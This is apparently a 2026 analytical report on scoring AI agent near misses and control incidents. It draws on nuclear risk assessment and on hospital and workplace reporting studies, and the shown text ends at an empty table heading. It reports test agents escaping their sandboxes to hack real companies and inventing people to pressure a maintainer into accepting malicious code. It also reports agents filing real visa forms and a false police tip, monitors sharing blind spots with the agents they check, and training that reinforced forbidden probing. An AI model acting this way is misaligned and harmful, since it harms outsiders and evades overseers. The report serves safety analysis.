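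Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had needed others, such as explicit limits in the instructions and monitoring that could intervene during a test. The models' behaviour also contributed. Anthropic later found that they had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

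Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration and hacked another company. On 18 September Google confirmed, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May.

Irregular, a security startup, ran the tests in the Meta and Google cases and was also Anthropic's partner. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the Meta case involved the same test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If so, the Meta and Anthropic incidents were a common-cause failure, the same kind of risk that storm debris posed to both diesels at Duane Arnold. Both developers had a control incident, but a shared fault is weaker evidence about each developer's own safety than two separate faults would be. The Gemini tests may have had the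 same fault, though sharing a contractor doesn't prove it.

### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a July exercise in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies that such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

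In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic reviewed the case in October and found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and mistakes in some of the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, staff investigated a security alert about data leaving the system and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but writes that in several cases the margin was "narrow"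 and depended on human vigilance.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases, which it considered much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data.

One unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's website and submitted the real form. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. The department processed none of them.

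On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone who matched a description. The site's spam filter caught the message before it reached investigators (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. It has since cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

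Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, which seems right because the model left the practice environment it was meant to stay in. Whether the police tip counts is more debatable. The instructions in that case ruled out creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not mention forms, so the classification depends on whether a ban on lying to the police was an implicit limit and whether one message in a spam folder is "significant". I expect most analysts to accept the implicit limit and argue about the significance.

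### Sorting the events

The nuclear categories need adapting for AI agents. The closest equivalent to an initiating event is an agent starting a course of action its operator did not authorize. A degraded condition must involve a missing or weak barrier that the operator was relying on. An internet connection left open by accident therefore counts, but the filters that AISI switched off on purpose do not, just as the NRC's models already allow for planned maintenance.

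In the table, "what stopped it" means whatever kept the event from going further, even if some harm had already happened.

| Type | Event | What stopped it | Designed or lucky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded condition | Unintended internet access at OpenAI, 26 May to 5 July | The agents overloaded a service, and staff took it offline | Mostly lucky |
| Degraded condition | Anthropic's test environments open to the internet, found in July | A review of old runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Mostly lucky |
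| Initiating event | Malicious code offered to an open-source project, July | The maintainer refused, and an AISI alert ended the runs | Designed, but dependent on one person's judgement |
| Initiating event | 20 visa applications, May and August | The forms were incomplete and the department processed none | Mostly lucky |
| Initiating event | False police tip, 18 July | A spam filter | Designed for a different problem |
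| Both | Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face's own response, then an OpenAI alert about other activity | Designed, but late and partly lucky |
| Both | Claude models in three organisations | One model stopped itself; the other two break-ins succeeded | No dependable barrier |
| Both | Meta's model in another company | The break-in succeeded | No effective barrier |
| Probably both | Gemini in three companies, May | The break-ins succeeded | No effective barrier |

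Several of the barriers that worked belonged to outsiders. Hugging Face's security staff, the maintainer and the operators of the police website had no part in the tests and did not know anyone was relying on them. Nuclear plants have test records for their backup diesel generators, but no developer has comparable records for outsiders' safeguards, such as spam filters.

The OpenAI case also makes the two categories harder to separate. A storm can cut off a reactor's outside power whether or not a backup diesel generator is weak, but OpenAI's agents searched for gaps and opened some themselves. Their unsanctioned actions in May created the degraded condition that other agents then used. An analyst who scored each stage separately and added the results could easily count the same danger twice.

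### Training, evaluation and customer use

Almost all of these events happened during evaluations, when developers often remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI's earliest warning signs, however, came from training, where rewards can strengthen whatever behaviour earns them. A stuck relief valve at a nuclear plant carries no such risk, because it doesn't make the valves at other plants more likely to stick. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during one training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, and that training then reinforced the habit.

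Anthropic's October report also covers the company's internal use of Claude. None of the events in the table came from customer use, and public products have more barriers. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic said that its public safeguards would have blocked the three break-ins. Both developers made these estimates themselves, after the events.

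The absence of customer cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers found many of these events by searching their own test records. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga points out that a developer can see what its agent tried to do, but only the customer can see what happened in the customer's systems.

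He counts about 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, and puts the true number of documented cases at more than 80. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. His firm has a commercial interest in the problem, but both figures could be right, depending on what counts as one incident. AISI's exercise could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions, and the summer events at OpenAI could count as one break-in or a dozen separate steps. The federal definition allows any of these counts, because it refers only to "an occurrence" involving one or more agents.

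## Scoring AI near misses without a validated event tree

In the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, an agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project, and the project's maintainer refused it. AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's plant models, so estimating how close the code came to causing serious harm requires another method.

### What a reactor analyst can rely on

Frontier AI has no agreed end state equivalent to core damage, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), analysts have not anticipated many of the possible large-scale harms. The paper proposes writing detailed catastrophe scenarios and separately estimating their likelihood and cost, as an insurance underwriter would.

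*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Californian law, SB 53, that ties catastrophic risk to events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Such an event could serve as an end state for scoring AI near misses, but it is cruder than core damage, and many steps separate it from a near miss such as a refused piece of code. Core damage is easier to model because it comes earlier in an accident and happens inside the plant. A comparable end state for AI might be an agent that has lasting control of outside systems and can't be shut down by its developer, but developers would first have to agree on it.

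A reactor has a known set of barriers, whereas an agent meets different ones in each task. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI system can find failure paths missing from the analyst's diagram. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. It is hard to give a barrier a fixed failure probability when an agent can keep looking for ways past it. If each attempt to get around a network block has a 1 percent chance of success, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

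Failure data are scarce too. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, write that the near misses that might help validate an AI risk model are "not well documented". Data can also go out of date quickly. A diesel generator's test record is still relevant next month, but a developer may have retrained its model by then. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

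### When one model watches another

Some oversight schemes use one AI model to check another. An event tree would show the checker as a separate barrier, but the two models may miss the same problems.

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. If that continues, monitors will become less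 independent of the models they check as people rely on them more.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a single score to capture how often two models are wrong at the same time and how often their wrong answers match. Agreement on wrong answers alone would miss the first. The score is based on how often both models made the same mistake when at least one was wrong, and it is corrected for chance. The paper also uses patterns in the models' writing to estimate how different they are. Among 38 models, the score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing a dissimilar monitor therefore seems to help, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce. All of this evidence comes from test questions, and monitors may behave differently when they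 watch an agent at work.

The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a harmful action has to get past two monitors, each of which misses 10 percent of such actions. If they err independently, both miss 1 percent. If 30 percent of the first monitor's misses come from a blind spot that the second shares, both miss:

0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.037

That is nearly four times as many. (These numbers are invented.) Nuclear analysts make the same common-cause correction for paired diesel generators, but they can estimate the shared fraction from industry records.

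The agent itself can be part of the common cause. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, whatever led the agent to treat an action as acceptable may also lead the monitor to approve it. According to the National Law Review, the federal practices offer a partial remedy for investigations by recommending that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the agent's family cross-check them.

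### Grading by outcome and remaining barriers

Analysts could use at least four methods without a validated event tree:

| Method | What the analyst needs | What the method produces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal grade | A credible outcome and a judgement of the remaining barriers | A grade, such as 1 to 5 |
| Event tree with expert judgement | A list of steps and a probability range for each | A probability with a wide range |
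| Reruns in simulation | The saved model, its environment and a record of the event | How often the event goes further |
| Ranking in pairs | People who can compare two events | An order from most to least dangerous |

The ordinal grade is the quickest to assign. As in aviation's ARMS matrix, the analyst asks what the most credible accident was and which barriers remained against it. For the refused code, the accident might be an attack on everyone who installed the software, and the main remaining barrier was one person's judgement. That would justify a high grade, although another analyst might give a lower one on the grounds that users would soon have discovered the code.

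Existing scales for AI incidents mostly grade harm rather than how close an event came to causing it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, each from 0 to 5, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). The data cover 1,498 incidents. AISI found no harm from the refused code, so that case would presumably rate 0 for direct harm.

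*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action an agent took on a seven-level scale from L0 to L6. A harmful action that a defence blocked gets L1, sending an attacker's material to an outside address gets L4, and sending out private content and then deleting the evidence gets L6. Software can calculate the grade from the agent's logs, which removes much of the disagreement between analysts. In one test, the scale showed that a defence had let through an action outside the agent's permitted scope, even though the usual measure counted no successful attacks. A panel of AI judges largely reproduced the grades, but the judges all tended to miss chains of escalating actions.

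This scale is for attacks in which someone plants malicious instructions, and the federal definition of a control incident excludes those attacks. The scale would also be awkward to apply to the maintainer's case, because the agent sent malicious code to an outsider, which suggests L4, but the code never took effect, which suggests L1.

The federal practices call for scoring the severity of near misses as well as incidents. But the two factors they mention for incidents are the uninstructed actions taken and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. A near miss may involve no significant action and no impact, so almost every near miss would score at the bottom of the scale. Companies will have to add a factor for what could have happened.

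Counting near misses as AI incidents is fairly new. In *AI Incident Management*, a May 2026 presentation, Raunak and Cihon of NIST proposed a working definition for misuse and malfunction that required harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that regulators and incident databases disagree about whether near misses count.

Incidents can also cluster in a few severity grades. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied severity weights to incidents with autonomous vehicles. The two lowest grades contained 96 percent of the incidents, and only three reached "Substantial", so the weighted totals added little to a simple count.

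An ordinal grade also depends on how well the analyst knows the barriers. Cloud security has a similar problem, because automated tools usually grade a weakness without checking its surroundings. Help Net Security's *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (2026) reports that researchers at Sola Security had an AI agent check 9,967 findings that such tools had graded "high". The agent lowered 58.5 percent of the grades, raised 16.6 percent, and left about a quarter unchanged. About half of its decisions depended on evidence from outside the resource with the weakness.

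The research comes from a vendor. The agent's rules also required more evidence to raise a grade than to lower one, which probably contributed to the lopsided result. A near-miss program might prefer the opposite rule, because too low a grade could end an investigation. Even so, the result suggests that analysts who grade an AI event from a short public description will often get the grade wrong.

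### An event tree filled by experts

Where nuclear analysts lack data, they ask experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this approach to AI. They calculate risk as:

frequency of triggering events × probability that the full sequence follows × harm

Experts estimate these quantities with the IDEA protocol, in which they answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws many random combinations of values from these ranges and shows how widely the results vary.

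Murray and colleagues mainly want to forecast how much AI will add to existing dangers such as cyberattacks. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how a model's test scores should change each part of the calculation. Scoring a past event is simpler because the triggering event has already happened, so the analyst needs only the probability of the remaining steps and a definition of the harm at the end. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because nobody knows enough to justify more precise numbers.

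Expert estimates have predictable faults. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. An expert who answered in August 2026, just after the Hugging Face break-in, might have overestimated the chance of another. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models in place of experts, which is cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues point out that asking AI models to estimate the risks of AI models is circular.

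The steps may also depend on one another. A tree with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that could be correlated, and a tree with ten quantities has 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, although this is rarely justified. They add that many models may underestimate total risk because they cover only some possible scenarios.

### Scoring the refused code

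The malicious code would have done severe harm only if the maintainer had accepted it, the project had distributed it widely, and it had done serious damage before anyone removed it. The ranges below are illustrative and don't come from an expert panel.

| Step | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer accepts the code | 0.02 | 0.3 | 15 |
| The project distributes it widely | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
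| It causes severe harm | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |
| All three | 2×10⁻⁶ | 7.5×10⁻³ | 3,750 |

When a diesel generator works during an event, NRC analysts still assign it its usual chance of failing. For the same reason, the maintainer's refusal doesn't count as certain. The refusal is also weak evidence of how reliable maintainers are. It has a 98 percent chance if the acceptance rate is 2 percent and a 70 percent chance if the rate is 30 percent, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.4.

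The final range runs from an average of one case of severe harm per 500,000 such events to one per about 130. On the NRC's scale for reactor events, the low end would fall just above the minimum for a precursor, and the high end would be among the significant precursors.

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives extremes that differ by a factor of 3,750. If each range is a 90 percent interval, the errors are independent, and values are spread evenly around the middle on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the product is narrower. It runs from about 10⁻⁵ to 1.5×10⁻³, a factor of about 150. But if an expert who is too optimistic about maintainers is also too optimistic about everything else, the errors aren't independent, and the range can be as wide as the full factor of 3,750.

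Wherever the true value lies in the range, better information about the chance of severe harm would help most. Knowing that chance exactly would reduce the spread from 3,750 to 75, whereas knowing the chance of wide distribution would only reduce it to 750. Analysts should therefore study what such code could do and how quickly users would notice it before they study how projects distribute software.

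The relative benefit of a new safeguard is also fairly stable. If the project required a second reviewer who caught 80 percent of the malicious code that the first accepted, every value in the range would fall by a factor of five. This assumes the 80 percent figure is right and applies to this attack, in which the agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The same trick might work on both reviewers.

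If the maintainer had accepted the code, the chance of severe harm would have risen to between 10⁻⁴ and 0.025, which is 3 to 50 times its level before the decision. Even without knowing the true probability of severe harm, a developer can conclude that its agent's behaviour left outsiders heavily dependent on one volunteer.

The numbers can't be used to claim that the event was safer or more dangerous than a particular reactor event, and they are too uncertain to sum across events. The total score for ten similar events would be somewhere between 2×10⁻⁵ and 0.075.

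The tree also leaves out other ways for the agent to succeed. Anthropic later found the model very hard to turn away from the attack, so an agent left running might have tried other projects. If it had approached ten, and each maintainer had decided independently, the chance that at least one accepted would have been between 18 and 97 percent. The low end is nine times the original 2 percent. The agent's persistence could therefore matter as much as any one maintainer's vigilance.

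A conditional score doesn't show how often agents take unsanctioned actions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions against treating the share of AISI's runs with such actions as a failure rate for commercial AI, because the testers had loosened the usual restrictions.

### Running the event again

AI developers can come much closer to replaying a near miss than reactor operators, who can't return a reactor to the moment before a valve stuck and run it again. A developer that has saved the model and its environment can restore the point at which the agent offered the code, connect the agent to a simulated project, and count how often the attack gets further over repeated runs.

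The federal practices already cover most of the materials needed to score a near miss. They recommend keeping model weights, training checkpoints, test environments and logs to the extent an investigation needs them. They also suggest replaying an incident to check that stronger controls would have caught it. A developer could use the same records to estimate the chance that the original controls would have failed.

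Public reports rarely contain enough information to score an AI near miss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of and access to the system, and information about its tools. The paper sorts causes into system factors, such as training data and the instructions built into a product; contextual factors, such as the task and a malicious web page the agent reads; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request.

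Investigators can test some of these causes one at a time by rerunning the simulation. If agents attacked the simulated project half as often after AISI corrected the mistakes in its instructions, those mistakes were probably an important cause. If the rate stayed the same, the investigators would have reason to look for other causes.

Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. This is a problem for investigators trying to recreate an exact event, but it matters less for scoring, because the analyst wants to measure how outputs vary between runs.

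Suppose the simulated maintainer accepts the code in 12 of 200 reruns. The estimated acceptance rate is 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10 percent. Using this interval in place of the original 0.02 to 0.3 would cut the spread in the final score from a factor of 3,750 to a factor of about 800. The spread would still be very wide because rerunning the agent doesn't show how far the software would spread or what damage it would do.

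The confidence interval also covers only chance variation between runs. The simulated maintainer would probably be another AI model or a set of rules, and either could be much easier or harder to fool than a volunteer who knows the project. Testing real maintainers without their consent would repeat the original offence. Researchers could recruit willing reviewers, but people who know they are being studied may be more careful than usual.

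By the rule of three, showing that an outcome has a probability below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 reruns in which it never happens. Analysts can reduce the number of runs by dividing the sequence into stages and restarting from runs saved at the end of each stage. If there are four stages and 10 percent of runs complete each one, they can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a few hundred runs per stage. But they have to know what the stages are, so the estimate could miss an unexpected route to disaster. They must also clear away what each run leaves behind, because later agents in AISI's exercise found and used what earlier ones had left.

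### Whether a model that recognises a test spoils the result

Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a rerun might behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because an attack on a simulated company would hurt nobody. The three break-ins at Anthropic make worse behaviour plausible, since the models had been told they were in a simulation and one stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

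The bias could be substantial in either direction. Suppose the true chance that an agent continues its attack is 10 percent, and it recognises 40 percent of the reruns as tests. If it never attacks in those, the observed rate falls to 6 percent. If it attacks in 30 percent of them, the observed rate rises to 18 percent:

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18

Analysts could look in the agent's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, and compare the runs with and without those signs. This would help only partly, because an agent may recognise a test without writing that down, and the two groups of runs may also differ in other ways.

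A better approach is to start each rerun from the recorded event instead of an imitation of it. The agent then sees the real messages and web pages up to the point where the rerun starts, and the simulation supplies only what comes next. The longer the rerun continues, the more artificial material the agent sees, so estimates for the first step are more trustworthy than those for the tenth.

The problem is also smaller if a developer only wants to know how dangerous its next test will be. The refused code was itself part of a test, so the developer can learn from reruns in similar conditions. They are much weaker evidence about what the model would do for a customer. Comparisons between two safeguards may still be useful if the model recognises both sets of reruns as tests equally often, but the analyst has to check this, since a new safeguard could itself reveal the test.

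### Ranking events in pairs

People can sometimes tell which of two events was more dangerous even if they can't put a probability on either. In this method, analysts see two events at a time and choose the one that came closer to severe harm. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns many such choices into a single ranking. It gives each event a strength and assumes that:

chance that an analyst ranks A above B = a / (a + b)

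If eight of ten analysts judge near miss A to be worse than near miss B, A's estimated strength is about four times B's. That ratio measures how consistently the analysts rank A above B, not how much more dangerous A was. If A was only slightly worse but everyone could see it, all ten analysts would choose A and the estimated ratio would have no upper limit.

Comparisons work best when two events share their most uncertain steps. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. That package had already passed the point at which the maintainer stopped the other attack. If the two pieces of code were equally likely to do severe harm once available, the uploaded package was 3 to 50 times as dangerous, whatever that probability was. The ranking therefore holds even though the absolute score ranged too widely to be helpful.

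The assumption of equal danger could be wrong, because an established project may have far more users than an unknown package. If the refused code, once accepted, would have been less than about three times as dangerous as the uploaded package, the package still ranks higher throughout the range of acceptance probabilities. If the refused code would have been more than 50 times as dangerous, it ranks higher. Between those values, the ranking depends on how likely the maintainer was to accept the code.

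Jackson and colleagues provide some indirect support for this method. They observe that two risk models can give widely different estimates of expected damage but rank the same intervention best, and they consider such agreement a positive sign. But their observation concerns risk models and interventions, and analysts may agree less about past events. The airline investigators who assessed 12 real events showed only low to moderate agreement.

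Comparing cases in pairs is manageable at the current scale. The roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October would make 435 pairs, but an efficient sorting method would need only about 150 comparisons. The number of cases depends on how analysts group related events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that EU rules for financial firms combine computer incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule would prevent one faulty test environment from filling the ranking with near-identical entries.

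Even an accurate ranking can't show whether the top event was alarming or all 30 were trivial. It also can't show whether risk is rising, because every year has a most dangerous event. Analysts could reduce the second problem by including a few old events in each new round as reference points.

### Whether accidents are chains of events

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to describing software accidents as chains of failures. An analyst can estimate how often a pump fails because pumps wear out, but software usually does what its code specifies. Software accidents happen because the specification was wrong for the situation or because several working parts interacted badly. MCAS on the 737 MAX worked as designed but acted on a false sensor reading, so an event tree with a branch for "software fails" would have missed the danger.

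Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts by identifying who or what controls each part of a system. Analysts then look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, including actions that come too late or not at all, and ask what could lead to them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to frontier AI.

The objection fits several of the 2026 events well. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real website through a combination of its assigned task, a shared name and an unintended internet connection. Arranging these facts as a series of independent barriers, each with its own chance of failing, would be artificial. An event tree also has no branch for how training can reinforce a forbidden action and make the next event more likely.

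These are good reasons to distrust an event tree as an explanation of an accident or as proof that a system is safe, but they are weaker reasons not to score events at all. Without a score, a developer with 30 near misses and enough staff to investigate five may choose the five that attracted the most publicity. STPA can reveal a long list of unsafe interactions, but it doesn't produce probabilities for deciding which to fix first.

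A rough score only needs to help developers choose what to investigate better than publicity or chance would. For the refused code, even a probability range spanning a factor of 3,750 suggests investigating the reliance on one maintainer. Investigators can then use STPA to ask why the agent was able to contact the maintainer, why nobody intervened sooner, and whether the agent's training had rewarded similar behaviour. Developers could also reserve some investigation time for randomly chosen low-scoring events, which might reveal dangers that the scores had missed.

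## Whether many near-miss reports signal a good culture or a high hazard

A developer that reports 72 near misses looks more dangerous than one that reports 36, but it may be the safer of the two. The number of reports depends on how often near misses happen, how often somebody notices them, and how often the people who notice pass them on:

reports per unit of work = hazard rate × share detected × share reported

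Take two invented developers, with a million hours of agent activity as the unit of work:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses per million agent-hours | 100 | 300 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Share of detected events reported | 90% | 40% |
| Reports per million agent-hours | 72 | 36 |

B has three times as many near misses as A but files half as many reports. Someone who sees only the bottom row can't work out the other rows, because B's 36 reports could equally come from a developer that has 50 near misses and detects and reports them as well as A does. Changes in the number of reports over time are just as ambiguous. If B bought better monitoring and detected 60 percent of its near misses instead of 30, its reports would double to 72 with no change in the hazard.

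Even the true hazard rate is an imperfect guide to culture, because some work is more dangerous than other work. A developer whose agents attack simulated networks will probably have more near misses per hour than one whose agents answer customers' questions. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) similarly criticizes research on workplace injuries for rarely adjusting for differences in hazard between industries.

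### Drug errors on eight hospital units

The best-known evidence that good teams can have higher recorded error rates comes from Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper of the same name. Investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight randomly chosen units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

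The units with the best ratings had the most detected errors, and the correlation between the error rate and the rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors, and she had several reasons for preferring this explanation to the idea that good managers cause mistakes. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the chart review. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. The rate of harmful drug reactions that involved no error was unrelated to the ratings.

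With only eight units, though, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Willingness to report may not explain the whole pattern either. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. If every unit had made errors equally often, the unit with the lowest rate would have revealed less than a tenth of its errors, even if the unit with the highest rate had revealed all of them. Investigators were reading the charts daily, so a gap that large probably means the units also differed in how many errors they made. Edmondson accepts that she couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones, so her study doesn't establish that the open units were safer.

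The differences were between units of the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson attributes them to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and to particular doctors and nurse managers. A nurse in one of the punitive units said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." If AI developers are similar, a company-wide count could combine reports from a team that reports everything with those from a team that is afraid to report.

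### English hospitals compared

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) tested the question on a much larger scale, using 18 months of incident reports that English hospitals sent to a national system. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff-survey results on safety culture and better ratings for risk management. But they didn't have lower standardised mortality, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its mix of patients.

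The National Patient Safety Agency, which collected the reports, told hospitals in a bulletin that high and consistent reporting tends to accompany other features of a stronger safety culture (NPSA, 2009). However, hospitals may get good risk-management ratings partly because they have busy reporting systems, in which case the ratings and the reporting rates overlap in what they measure.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison after reporting had grown to over a million incidents a year. Across English hospital trusts in 2011, the correlation between reporting rate and mortality was −0.01. With about 148 trusts, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.15, so a strong link in either direction is unlikely. Patients' ratings of their care were not significantly linked to reporting either.

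Reporting rates did tend to be higher in trusts where staff said reporting was encouraged (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where they said people involved in incidents were punished (−0.18). Both links are weak, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in rates between trusts. According to the paper's abstract, hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims against them, but in its tables this link isn't statistically significant, and reports of harm were more common where there were more claims.

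The lack of correlation between incident reports and mortality is hard to interpret. Howell and colleagues cite evidence that standardised mortality is only weakly related to avoidable deaths, so even a perfect measure of incidents might not have predicted standardised mortality. Another possible explanation follows from the formula. If a good hospital has half as many incidents as a bad one but reports twice the share of them, both file the same number of reports. Across many hospitals, these two effects could cancel and leave no correlation.

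When the share of errors reported is low, it can also change much more easily than the hazard. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison with patients' case notes, which found that the national system had picked up only 5 percent of harmful errors. A hospital that raised its share from 5 to 10 percent would double its count while still missing nine errors in ten. Regulators were using reporting rates to compare the safety of hospitals, which Howell and colleagues advise against.

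### Injuries missing from the log

Research on workplace injuries gives a better idea of how large the distortion can be, because an injury often leaves a record somewhere else. Tahira Probst and two colleagues studied 37 construction companies whose 2,400 workers were building a semiconductor factory (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013, *Construction Workers’ Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*). They compared the injury logs that federal law requires with the injuries reported to the project's insurance program. Companies with a poor safety climate had left 81 percent of eligible injuries unreported, compared with 47 percent at companies with a good one (Park and Yoon, 2021, *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*).

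If one company of each kind had 100 injuries that belonged in the log, then at these rates the company with the poor climate would log 19 and the other would log 53. The company with the poor climate could have nearly three times as many injuries per worker as the other before its log looked worse.

Those injuries had already reached the insurer, so employers probably knew about many of them but didn't record them in the official log. Washington State University's *Accident under reporting and safety climate* distinguishes this kind of under-reporting from workers never telling their employer. An AI developer can lose reports at the same two steps. B's 40 percent could mean that engineers tell their managers about 80 percent of the events they detect and managers pass on half of those. In that case, protecting engineers from blame would address only the smaller of the two losses.

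Workers also leave many injuries unreported. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20 and 91 percent of workers had not reported an injury or illness. Much of that range arises because the studies asked different questions. The 20 percent figure is the share of carpentry apprentices who had ever failed to report one to management, and the 91 percent figure is the share of nursing-home workers with back pain who had filed no compensation claim. In Moore and colleagues' own survey of 135 construction workers, 36 said they had left an injury unreported. Most of the 36 thought it was too small to report, and a quarter feared that contractors wouldn't hire them again.

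A poor climate can also raise the hazard while suppressing reports. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* (2017) followed 214 hospital employees in 18 teams and linked their survey answers to the hospital's injury register. The two sources agreed only 36 percent of the time. Where employees thought senior managers cared little about their psychological health, they had more injuries and left more of them unreported. This pattern would make developer B look safer than A.

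### Separating the hazard from the reporting

An analyst can break the product apart with a second source of events that doesn't depend on the developer's willingness to report. Suppose auditors search a random sample of each developer's agent logs and find 50 near misses at each company. They then check how many of the 50 the developer had already detected and reported:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
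|---|---|---|
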